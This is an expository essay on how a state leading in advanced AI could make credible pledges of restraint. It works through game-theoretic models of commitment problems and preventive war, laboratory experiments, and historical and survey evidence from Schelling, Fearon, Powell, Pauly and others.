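# Credible commitment by a dominant state that can renounce its own limits

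## What makes a state's promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because, when the time comes, the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or be unable to break it. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why some bargains hold and others are never made, even when both sides would gain. A bank, for example, will lend to a company only if it can sue the company. Governments find it harder than companies to make credible promises because no court can reliably penalize a government for breaking one. The problem is greatest for a dominant state, which is so strong that no other state or institution can force it to keep its promises.

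Advanced AI may produce such a state. The AI leader is the state whose government controls or can call on the most capable AI systems. It might promise not to use its lead against weaker states, whether nuclear-armed rivals, dependent allies or small non-aligned countries. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what could make others believe such a promise from the United States. They present restraint as one option to weigh against others. By restraint they mean deciding not to "trample" other countries, that is, not to use an AI advantage to undermine their survival.

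How much the promise matters depends on how big a lead AI can give. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all others and to stay in that position. Whether AI could ever confer one is disputed. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without provoking devastating retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks this is unlikely because the leader would need either a first strike that destroys all its rival's weapons or a near-perfect defence. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that no one can rehearse, and the rival might get around the defence by hiding small nuclear devices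 inside the leader's territory. Patell and Guest also have doubts, but they note that foreign governments may act on the fear of such an advantage while it is still unclear whether one is possible.

### What credibility is, and what it is not

Patell and Guest call a pledge to do or not do something in the future a commitment, and they call it credible if adversaries believe that its maker will uphold it. Game theorists also require that this belief rest on the maker's incentives, which must make keeping the promise the rational choice when the time comes. People sometimes believe promises that fail this test, and are sometimes right to, but a government that stakes its country's survival on another government's word has good reason to apply the test.

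A promise can be sincere without being credible. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, the article that laid out much of the theory, describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Even if the prisoner sincerely promises to keep quiet, nothing will hold him to the promise once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper. Silence then serves the prisoner's own interest, so the kidnapper can let him go. Conversely, a government that wants to break its promise may still be credible if breaking it would ruin the government.

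A treaty makes a breach unlawful, which may influence a government's own officials and judges, but legal form alone does not make a promise credible. To judge whether the treaty will hold, a rival needs to know who, if anyone, will penalize a breach.

A record of kept promises is better evidence, but it shows how a state behaves under the conditions in which it built that record. A state that kept its word for thirty years while its rivals could hurt it may behave differently once they cannot. Patell and Guest raise this doubt about using American conduct today to predict American conduct after a decisive lead.

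A promise can also be believed and then not kept, as happened in Libya. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reconstructs the 2003 bargain in which Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme. Qaddafi suspected that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and then attack anyway. The two governments took pains to persuade him otherwise, and he accepted the risk. In 2011, American and British airpower helped to topple him. The assurance was credible in the loose sense that it was enough to close the deal, but in the game theorist's sense it was either never credible or had stopped being credible by 2011.

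### Threats and assurances

A threat is a promise to do harm, usually if the other side does something unwelcome. An assurance is a promise not to do harm, or not to use an advantage. Threats and assurances often occur together. Pauly points out that "stop or I'll shoot" also implies a promise not to shoot someone who stops, and without that promise the person has no reason to stop. He cites a senior Bush administration official who, when asked at the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq what Iran should learn from the war, answered, "Take a number." Iran could not tell from this answer whether anything it did would spare it.

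An assurance attached to a threat promises the target that it will not be punished if it complies. Pauly distinguishes this from a promise to defend an ally and from the plain message "I mean you no harm", which in his classification includes non-aggression pacts and promises of neutrality. An AI leader's pledge of restraint belongs to this last category because, at least on its face, it does not require others to do anything except believe it.

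Threats and assurances also differ in what happens after they succeed. Those who make deterrent threats often do not want to carry them out, and Schelling observes that they will not have to if the threats work. When an assurance works, the weaker state believes the leader and lowers its guard, and the leader must keep its promise from then on despite the temptation to take advantage.

### Why nobody can enforce it

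Textbooks list both the right to sue and the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Schelling explains that the right to be sued is a privilege because it is in effect the power to make a promise. A company that no one can sue will struggle to borrow money or sign a contract with anyone it might injure.

States mostly lack that power. Scholars of international relations call their situation anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, names two conditions that together undermine agreements: states may be unable to commit themselves to carrying out an agreement, and they may also have reasons to renege on it. When both hold, the result can be a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side will later want to break it and both know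 this.

States still keep many promises, often because they expect to deal with each other again and cheating would lose them more in future bargains than it gained in this one. Schelling adds that the parties can create such a future by dividing a large exchange into small pieces. Two donors who have each agreed to give a million dollars if the other does may both hold back for fear of going first. If they alternate small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Where no such arrangement will work, the parties may have to change the physical situation. Schelling's example is two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to destroy its usefulness to be sure of it. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short look back at this work, gives Schelling's examples of older, more personal devices, such as ancient enemies exchanging hostages, drinking wine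 from the same glass and marrying their sons and daughters to each other.

Most of these substitutes depend on the other side's ability to respond to a broken promise, if only by refusing the next deal. Dominance weakens that ability. A weaker state can still refuse to trade with a dominant state or criticize it, but it cannot force the dominant state to comply, and if the lead grows large enough, the weaker state's refusals may stop mattering. Carrying out a deal in instalments also helps less if the dominant state can gain more from one large betrayal than from all the remaining instalments.

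### A promise worked through as a game

A two-move game illustrates the difficulty. The leader has pledged not to use its advantage. The weaker state moves first and either accepts or refuses the pledge. Accepting might mean that it shelves a weapons programme or lets the leader's AI systems into its ministries and power grid. If it accepts, the leader then keeps or breaks the pledge. Each outcome has a number for each side, showing how much that side values it, and both sides know these numbers.

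| Outcome | Leader | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker state refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker state accepts, leader keeps the pledge | 2 | 2 |
| Weaker state accepts, leader breaks the pledge | 4 | −3 |

We can solve such a game by reasoning backwards from the last move. If the weaker state accepts, the leader gets 2 by keeping its word or 4 by breaking it, so it breaks it. The weaker state can foresee this. Accepting would leave it with −3 and refusing with 0, so it refuses. Both end with 0, although each would have received 2 if the weaker state had accepted and the leader had kept its word. Neither side has misunderstood the other or acted from spite. The leader ends up 2 worse off because it was free to break its word.

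Now suppose the leader incurs a penalty of 3 if, and only if, it breaks the pledge. Breaking the pledge is then worth 4 − 3 = 1, while keeping it is still worth 2. The weaker state can see that the leader will keep its word, so it accepts, and each state gets 2. The leader is better off because it exposed itself to a penalty that it never incurs.

A penalty deters cheating only if it exceeds what the leader gains by cheating. Here the leader gains an extra 2, so any penalty above 2 is enough. If breaking the pledge were worth 40, a penalty of 3 would not deter the leader, and the penalty would have to exceed 38. Patell and Guest worry about a decisive AI lead because the gains from exploiting it might far exceed the political and reputational consequences that ordinarily restrain governments.

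The weaker state also doesn't need to be certain that the leader will keep its word. If it thinks the leader will do so with probability *p*, accepting is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) to it on average, which is more than the 0 it gets by refusing whenever *p* is above 0.6. Pauly makes a similar point about real targets of coercion, who concede without perfect assurance because every concession is partly a bet. In the game, the penalty lets the weaker state work out whether keeping the promise is in the leader's interest, instead of guessing at the leader's character.

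The penalty must also meet three conditions that the arithmetic leaves out. The weaker state must know about it, someone must be able to tell when the leader has broken the pledge, and the leader must be unable to cancel the penalty. Schelling notes that compliance is often unobservable, as when a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", so the parties have to base their agreement on something they can observe. Compliance with a promise not to misuse AI is often unobservable too. If the leader can cancel the penalty afterwards, it has the same incentive to break the promise as it had without one.

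### The advantage of being able to bind oneself

Schelling argued that a stronger party can gain by limiting its own choices, and he meant this to sound paradoxical. He wrote that a bargainer's hold over an opponent may come from "the power to bind oneself". In his main example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows it is untrue. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

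Schelling himself noted that the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to call off the bet. A contract of this kind shifts the negotiation to the third party, and it binds only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or hard to tempt. The problem is worse for a dominant state, because it may be able to bribe or bully whoever holds its penalty, such as a foreign bank or an international body.

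The power to bind oneself lets the house buyer take a larger share from the seller, and it also lets the leader in the trust game make both sides better off. A state that found a sure way to bind itself to promises might therefore use it to bind itself to threats as well. No state has found one, and Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a "simple, universal way" to make such commitments. He concluded that the subject was mainly empirical, a matter of who can commit, by what means, and whether the other side will see that they have done so.

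### Why a leader would want others to believe it

One reason for a state on its way to dominance to make its promises credible is that others can still withhold cooperation or arm themselves. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum essay mainly about bargaining between AI systems, lists lost trade and the resources continually spent on arms races and mutual monitoring among the consequences of unenforceable promises. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that part of the danger comes from expectations, because if governments believe that whoever first builds AI of human-level generality will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, the resulting race puts the United States itself at risk.

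A state that expects to become weaker than its rival can also attack first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have started such preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They are cautious about predicting one over AI, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late, and it is hard to picture the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computing. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Some strategists expect the threat of sabotaging AI projects to serve as a deterrent short of war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that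 this threat is not credible, so the weaker side has a credibility problem too.

Patell and Guest therefore base the case for restraint on the leader's self-interest. A preventive war against a near-equal would do severe harm to the United States even if it had a good chance of winning, and they point out that at times in the Cold War it designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its capacity to win a nuclear war. Their argument applies only for a limited time. In the trust game, the leader gains from the penalty only because the weaker state's refusal hurts the leader. Once a leader can take what it wants whether or not anyone accepts its pledge, it has little reason to make its pledge believable, and the weaker state has little left to withhold. Both states therefore have the most to gain from a binding promise while the lead is still incomplete.

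## Promises made before a shift in power

A pledge that the AI leader makes while its lead is small is tested mainly after the lead has grown, when those who accepted it may no longer be able to do much about a breach. Political scientists know this kind of promise mainly from preventive war, the worst result of its failure. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) begins with the puzzle of why rational governments fight. Both sides lose something in a war, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils it would produce. An explanation of the war has to show why they did not.

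One of Fearon's two main answers is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reason to bluff. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not resolve the disagreement by telling Russia this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it and explaining the war plan might have ruined the plan.

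The other answer is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both sides know everything relevant, including each other's aims and the odds of winning. In practice the two causes mix, but they call for different remedies. An AI leader that opens its laboratories to a rival's inspectors may clear up a misunderstanding about what its systems can do, but the inspections don't stop it from using those systems later, and they may convince the rival that the danger is real.

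Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), uses the 1930s to show why private information can't fully explain war. As Britain grew steadily surer of the kind of adversary it faced in Hitler, it became less willing to accommodate him. If uncertainty about his demands had caused the war, Britain would have conceded enough to avoid it once it learned what they were.

### The premises

Powell's account of the commitment problem has four premises. First, two sides are dividing a stream of benefits, and neither can commit to a future division. Second, either side can use force to lock in an expected share of the stream. Third, using force destroys some of the benefits. Fourth, the share each side could lock in changes from one period to the next.

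Without any one of these conditions, the reason for war disappears. If the states could bind themselves, they would sign a deal and keep it. If force could not secure lasting gains, attacking now would not protect a state that expects to weaken. If fighting took no lives or resources, war would not be wasteful and there would be no puzzle to explain. If power did not shift, a bargain that suited both states today would continue to suit them.

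### A prize divided twice

Suppose two states can divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, or they can fight. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on, so a war today settles both periods. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7 but a war tomorrow with probability 0.2. The rising state, which represents the AI leader, makes the offers. Both states value tomorrow as much as today, and both know all the numbers.

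If the declining state attacks today, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the rising state can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5.

Tomorrow, the declining state could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting over the one remaining prize, so the rising state will have no reason to offer it more than 0.1, whatever it promises today. The rising state can also hand over no more than the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. The best peace that the declining state can believe in is therefore worth 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and it attacks because this is less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting today.

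| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Best peace the declining state can believe in | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A binding deal, if one were possible | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both states would prefer the binding deal to war. The deal fails because the rising state would have to hand over at least 0.4 tomorrow, when it could get away with 0.1. The rising state loses heavily from this failure. It would give up all of today's prize to avoid the war, but even that would not prevent it.

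The problem disappears if the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow is 0.5 instead of 0.2. It could then get 0.4 by fighting tomorrow, so the rising state would have to offer it 0.4, and a believable peace would be worth up to 1.4. More generally, if the declining state's chance of winning is *p*₁ today and *p*₂ tomorrow, and war reduces its payoff by *c*, it attacks when 2*p*₁ − *c* is greater than 1 + *p*₂ − *c*, or equivalently when *p*₂ is below 2*p*₁ − 1. If *p*₁ is 0.7, it attacks when *p*₂ is below 0.4.

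The cost of war has dropped out because a higher cost makes an attack today less attractive but also weakens the declining state's threat to fight tomorrow, which lowers tomorrow's offer by the same amount. These effects stop cancelling once the cost passes 0.2, because the declining state then has nothing to gain by fighting tomorrow. Tomorrow's offer can't fall below zero, so any further cost only makes attacking today less attractive. Above 0.4, the declining state no longer attacks. It accepts all or most of today's prize and gets nothing tomorrow. This avoids war, but the rising state's promise is no more credible than before.

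The rising state need not be hostile, as long as it prefers more to less. In Fearon's reading, the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, not because it expects an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

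The declining state also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight tomorrow unless it receives a decent share. If it could, it might not need to fight today. In the example, though, this would barely help. The rising state would get 0.7 by fighting tomorrow, so no threat could extract more than 0.3 from it, and the declining state's total would be 1.3, exactly what it gets from war. Powell bases his general condition on this limit, that no promise is credible if it would leave the rising state with less than it could take by force.

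### Bargaining over power itself

In the example the rising state can give away prizes but not strength. Fearon noticed that it might want to give away strength too, and Chadefaux (2011) developed the idea in *Bargaining over power*. He takes a two-period model of this kind and lets each offer cover capabilities as well as the prize. The division of capabilities then determines each side's chance of winning in the next period. With this change the states never go to war, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. With the numbers above, the rising state could give up enough strength to leave the declining state with a 0.5 chance of winning in the second period. The rising state would then get 0.7 over the two periods, compared with the 0.5 it could expect if the declining state attacked.

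States have made bargains of this sort. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War, the United States had the money to outbuild every other fleet and had announced that it would create a navy second to none. It then called the conference that produced the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the fleets of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, the powers restored the balance by partitioning Poland and giving Austria a piece. Small countries might suffer similarly if two AI powers begin to trade capabilities for reassurance.

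Chadefaux suspects there are many more cases, because a state that expects its growth to alarm others may quietly hold back, leaving no treaty or crisis as evidence. He may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because every war that did not happen can be counted in its favour, whether or not anyone bargained.

His proof also assumes that capabilities handed over today stay handed over until the next round. A scrapped battleship nearly meets that assumption because a replacement takes years to build, but an idle data centre doesn't because its owner can switch it back on.

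Chadefaux lists conditions under which the bargain fails, and AI seems to meet most of them. Some capabilities, such as knowledge and experience, are hard to give up. Others can't be given up in small amounts. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, so it may be able to offer only too much or too little. The same resource may also be a source of both strength and prosperity. He suggests that China, for example, may be unwilling to slow its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours. AI is an extreme case of this, since a system that designs medicines or writes software for a bank may also be useful to an army. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House volume that the civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors could separate them only by looking deep into a state's economic and military secrets.

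A dominant state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against all the others, and it may decide that fighting the first rival would be less damaging. Domestic politics can also make concessions difficult. In 1930 someone tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi, who had signed a further naval agreement that many on the right regarded as treason. A later government may also reverse its predecessor's concessions.

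Bargaining over power can therefore solve the commitment problem, and Chadefaux is justified in concluding that a large shift in power between two states doesn't by itself explain a war. But the leading state has to be able to give up something that matters, in the right amount, and in a way it can't quickly reverse.

### How large, how fast and how foreseeable

In these models, a shift in power must be large to cause a war, and it is more likely to cause one if it is sudden. Suppose the example runs for six periods, with a prize of 1 in each and the same one-off cost of 0.1 for war, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.45. If the whole fall comes after the first period, immediate war is worth 4.1 to the declining state and the best believable peace only 3.15, so it attacks. If its chance falls by 0.05 a period instead, the best believable peace is worth 4.15, so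 it doesn't attack. A slow decline leaves it strong enough in the middle periods to insist on a good share then, without relying on earlier promises.

The two-period game gives a different result for the same fall in power. If the declining state's chance of winning a war tomorrow is 0.45, a believable peace is worth 1.35 to it and war is worth 1.3, so nobody fights. The result changes with how long the declining state expects to be weak.

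The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power needed to cause it. In a version of the model where war destroys a fixed fraction *d* of all future benefits, Powell finds that even very patient states fight only if the loss of power exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the declining state's chance of winning has to drop by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to cause a war.

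Concessions can shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands were worth little to Finland, but the Finns feared he would use them to press further demands, and their refusal led to the Winter War. A government that lets the AI leader's systems run its ministries or power grid would be making the same type of concession. Powell, citing later work by Fearon, reports that two states in this position do not fight as long as each concession shifts the balance only slightly. The stronger side asks for a little more each time, and the weaker side finds accepting each demand barely better than war. This avoids war, but it would be a poor outcome for a weaker state that had relied on a promise of restraint.

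All of this assumes that the declining state expects the shift, though it need not be certain. If the state in the two-period example thinks that its odds might fall to 0.2 and will otherwise stay at 0.7, it attacks once it puts the chance of the fall above 60 percent. It does so even if the fall would never have happened. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, applies the same point to fears of an AI-enabled disarming strike. An unforeseen shift is safer in one respect, because nobody fights to prevent it. But the weaker state then learns that it needed a binding promise only after it has lost the means to bargain for one.

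Powell also describes a route to war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the continuing expense worse than a war that would end the need for deterrence. In 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to keep up its deterrent indefinitely, the cost "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower did not give in to the temptation to go to war, but an AI race in which each side must match the other's spending year after year could create the same temptation.

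### What happens in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely measure how leaders weigh the future from historical cases, so Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested Fearon's model in a laboratory. In each anonymous pair of students, a proposer suggested how to divide a resource worth 1, and a responder accepted or rejected the offer. If the responder rejected it, both players lost 0.2 and a lottery decided who got the resource in that and every later period. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from the second period on, so the responder was the declining power. After each period a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. The chance of continuing was 0.3 for half of the 72 participants and 0.7 for the other half.

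In this game, a longer future should make cooperation harder, because it means more periods in which the responder is weak. Most research on cooperation suggests the opposite, since people who expect to meet again have more to lose by cheating. The model predicts that responders will reject no first offers in the group with a 0.3 chance of continuing and every first offer in the group with a 0.7 chance.

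The students' choices shifted in the predicted direction but fell far short of those extremes. In the second round, when they had some experience, responders rejected 51 percent of first offers in the group with the short future and 63 percent in the group with the long one. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08 on a one-sided test). It was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, where the rates were 45 and 61 percent, and clearer still among offers of 0.7 or more.

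The 51 percent matters as much as the gap, because the theory predicts zero. Part of the explanation is that proposers offered too little. When the future was short, the theory predicts an offer of 0.73, but proposers offered 0.63 on average, up from 0.56 in the first round. Responders in both groups also rejected almost every offer below half, which looks more like a dislike of unfairness than a calculation about power. Tingley's experiment therefore supports the claim that a longer period of weakness makes people more willing to fight now, but it gives much less support to any exact threshold.

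In other laboratory experiments that varied the commitment problem and private information separately, the commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference once power was shifting. In a later experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that preventive wars almost vanished when fighting was expensive and the rising side made a large enough first offer. This suggests that early generosity can partly substitute for a binding promise, provided that war is costly enough for the declining side to want a reason not to fight. The participants were students playing for about twenty dollars, so the experiments are weak evidence about how cabinets behave, but they do show that people can act on the logic.

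### Would AI cause such a shift?

Those who think so stress how quickly power could shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay, applies Fearon's two causes of war to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war. In the Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage observes that decisions by private companies already change the competitive balance within weeks or months, and he expects these changes to come faster as AI systems do more of the research. If a lead in AI helps its holder build the next generation sooner, a modest lead could become a large one before a rival can respond. And if Pimpale is right that a large enough lead could let one nuclear power disarm another, the rival's power might fall as steeply as in the example.

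Thirty years after setting out the theory, Fearon doubts that AI will cause the kind of power shift it describes, at least between nuclear powers. In his chapter for Perry World House, he uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly, to cover everything from present systems to superintelligence. He argues that before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its army and economy relative to its enemy's, but a nuclear state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a minuscule economy, yet the enormous American advantage in warheads, tanks and soldiers has not made the country possible to invade or noticeably easier to coerce. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict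 between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running risks and the side that cares more may win.

To escape this, a state leading in AI would need a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, both of which Fearon thinks unlikely. A strike would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, hidden stockpiles and cheap decoys all at once. A cyberattack on the command system would probably disable it only temporarily. Fearon doubts a perfect defence because states already work around defences they fear. Worries about American missile defence, for example, appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. He concedes that the argument would fail if AI could control the minds of generals or heads of government, but thinks the world would then have many worries besides nuclear weapons.

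This argument is strong on invasion but weaker as an answer to Fearon's own theory, in which the declining state fears a bad peace more than an attack. A nuclear arsenal protects what he calls truly vital interests, but it may not protect a country's export markets, its influence over its neighbours or its say in how the world governs AI. A large AI lead could shift bargaining power over all of these. Fearon allows for something like this when he says that AI could help its holder seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power.

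The nuclear argument does make war less likely. In the example, a declining state does not attack once its losses from war would exceed 0.4, and attacking a nuclear-armed AI leader would bring far greater losses. A nuclear-armed rival may therefore decline, disbelieve every promise it hears, and still not fight. Fearon does not rule out danger while power is shifting. If AI makes existing arsenals more vulnerable, states will hurry to restore their ability to retaliate, and a crisis in the meantime could be more likely to escalate because each side fears that the other will strike first.

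The gains from AI may also come gradually and unevenly, which in the six-period example was enough to keep the peace. Fearon argues that machine learning makes rapid progress on well-defined problems such as protein folding, but that turning even a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a weapon still requires factories, supply chains and thousands of small decisions on which people and organizations disagree. An army must then learn to use it. The most important military advantage may go to whichever state reorganizes its defence industry best, and he thinks this depends more on government and society than on AI.

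Brundage and Fearon are partly talking about different things, since AI capabilities can improve within months while the power a state derives from them grows over years. The delay will vary. Software that breaks into a rival's networks needs no factory, and Fearon says he does not know whether one side could find every flaw in its own systems while disabling the other's. AI that is good at engineering and management might also shorten the delays he has in mind. Even a gradual shift is reassuring only if the rival can see that it is gradual. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, regards a long period of uncertainty about what each side has built as the main danger, because governments are most likely to misjudge one another during that time.

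This offers little reassurance to states without nuclear weapons. Fearon writes that AI would make armies better at taking territory from a non-nuclear opponent, and mentions the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Preventive war is no remedy for such a state. If it has a 10 percent chance of winning today in the two-period example, war is worth only 0.1 to it, so the leader can keep it quiet by offering 0.1 today and nothing tomorrow. The state's failure to object to the leader's pledge is therefore not evidence that it believes the pledge.

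Such a state can still look for protection elsewhere. Fearon remarks that before nuclear weapons, a country in North Korea's position would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had another great power as an ally. By the same reasoning, non-nuclear states that fear the AI leader have a motive to find a nuclear-armed patron or build their own bomb before the lead is complete.

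## Why greater strength makes assurances harder to believe

States can doubt another state's promises even when its power is not growing. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), treat the commitment problem behind preventive war as an extreme form of a more general problem. A weaker state may doubt an assurance even if the deal would not shift power at all, because the other side is already strong enough to make new demands.

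Cebul and colleagues argue that strength makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so. A state that would probably win a war is more willing to start one, so others believe its threats. That willingness remains after the target gives in. The stronger the state, the more likely it is to follow one successful demand with another, and the less its target can trust a promise that the first demand is the last. Cebul and colleagues do not claim to know which effect is larger, and they think it is hard to say in advance at what point more power starts to do a threatening state more harm than good.

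Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. His broader version covers anything a state does to make its threats more believable. A government may recruit allies or persuade its legislature to pass harsh sanctions, and then lose control of the punishment. In 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry and agreed to let it leave. His Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles for no pay except plunder, attacked the departing column. Montcalm seems to have meant his promise, but he could not keep it without his allies' cooperation.

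The same fear arises when a strong state has several complaints against one target. South Africa's leaders concluded in the 1970s and 1980s that conceding on their nuclear programme would not end sanctions while apartheid continued, so they had little reason to concede. A concession may also reveal something the stronger state didn't know, such as how advanced a secret programme is, and so provoke further demands.

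The promises discussed so far accompany threats. A state that makes threats gets some benefit from its strength even if the target distrusts its assurance, because the target may still give in out of fear. An AI leader that pledges restraint without making a threat gets no such benefit, since it only wants others to trust it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, draws this contrast for rising powers. When a rising state signals that it will fight over something, its growing power makes the signal more believable, since it will be even readier to fight later, but that same growth makes its signals of good intentions less believable.

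### An experiment with American respondents

Cebul and colleagues tested their argument in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 and advised the American president. China was demanding that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. China would harass American forces in nearby waters if the United States refused, but the Chinese president looked forward to peaceful relations if it agreed.

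The researchers randomly varied whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or had since pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it. Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused, which measures belief in the threat, and even if it agreed, which measures disbelief in the assurance. They also chose how firmly the United States should resist. The table gives the average change, in points, that each of these two factors produced.

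| Fact in the scenario | Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | Belief in the assurance (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | no clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Both predictions about assurances held, but the effects are small. Military superiority explains less than 1 percent of the variation in how far respondents believed the assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's *Supplemental Appendix* (2020) reports results under the strictest correction for running several tests at once. With that correction, the effect of power on belief in the assurance misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in the simplest comparison (*p* = 0.067) but passes it when the analysis controls for respondents' characteristics (*p* = 0.027). The effect of China's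 record with Vietnam easily passes the threshold in both analyses. This effect is larger, at 0.49 points, among the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a degree, the group most like policymakers.

Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to give in overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that strength makes assurances less believable, but not the claim that strength makes coercion fail. Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power could make a target less willing to give in if it already believes the threat completely, because the added power would then only weaken the assurance, but they did not test this. For a leader that makes a promise without a threat, only the effect on the assurance matters, and that effect was negative.

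### Why weak states resist strong ones

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) had already offered a different reason why weak states defy much stronger ones. A weak state that gives in may look like an easy target, so it resists to discourage later demands. The strong state could make up for this by asking for less or by offering something in return. But Sechser argues that its strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much the target values its own reputation, and so to offer too little. His main example is Finland's refusal of Stalin's demands in 1939.

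Cebul and colleagues think the explanation can be simpler. The target resists because it expects further intolerable demands whether or not it complies, not because it wants to influence what the strong state does next. It would gain nothing by complying, so it may as well keep what it has.

Both accounts predict that weak states will resist more when they expect more demands. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) found support for this in data on more than 200 threats, but the result doesn't show which account is right. The accounts imply different remedies. If Sechser's is right, an AI leader could win acceptance by sharing enough of the benefits of its technology. If the simpler account is right, sharing alone would not be enough, because a leader that can make new demands at will can also take back what it shared.

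Evidence from inside two governments favours the simpler account, that rulers fear a confession will bring further punishment. In his concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly reports that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi each made concessions after learning how much their opponents already knew about their weapons programmes. This knowledge would ease that fear, but it would do little to comfort a ruler who worried about looking weak.

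### How often strong states' threats succeed

If strength undermines assurances, strong states should succeed at coercion less often than their military power would suggest. Pauly cites three studies in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 and 31 percent of the time, and a fourth in which stronger states in general succeeded 36 percent of the time.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. It counts a threat as successful only if the target complied in full. Threats succeeded in 59 of the 163 cases (36 percent) where the threatening state spent more on its armed forces than the target, and in 28 of the 47 cases (60 percent) where it spent less. Nuclear-armed states that threatened non-nuclear ones succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases.

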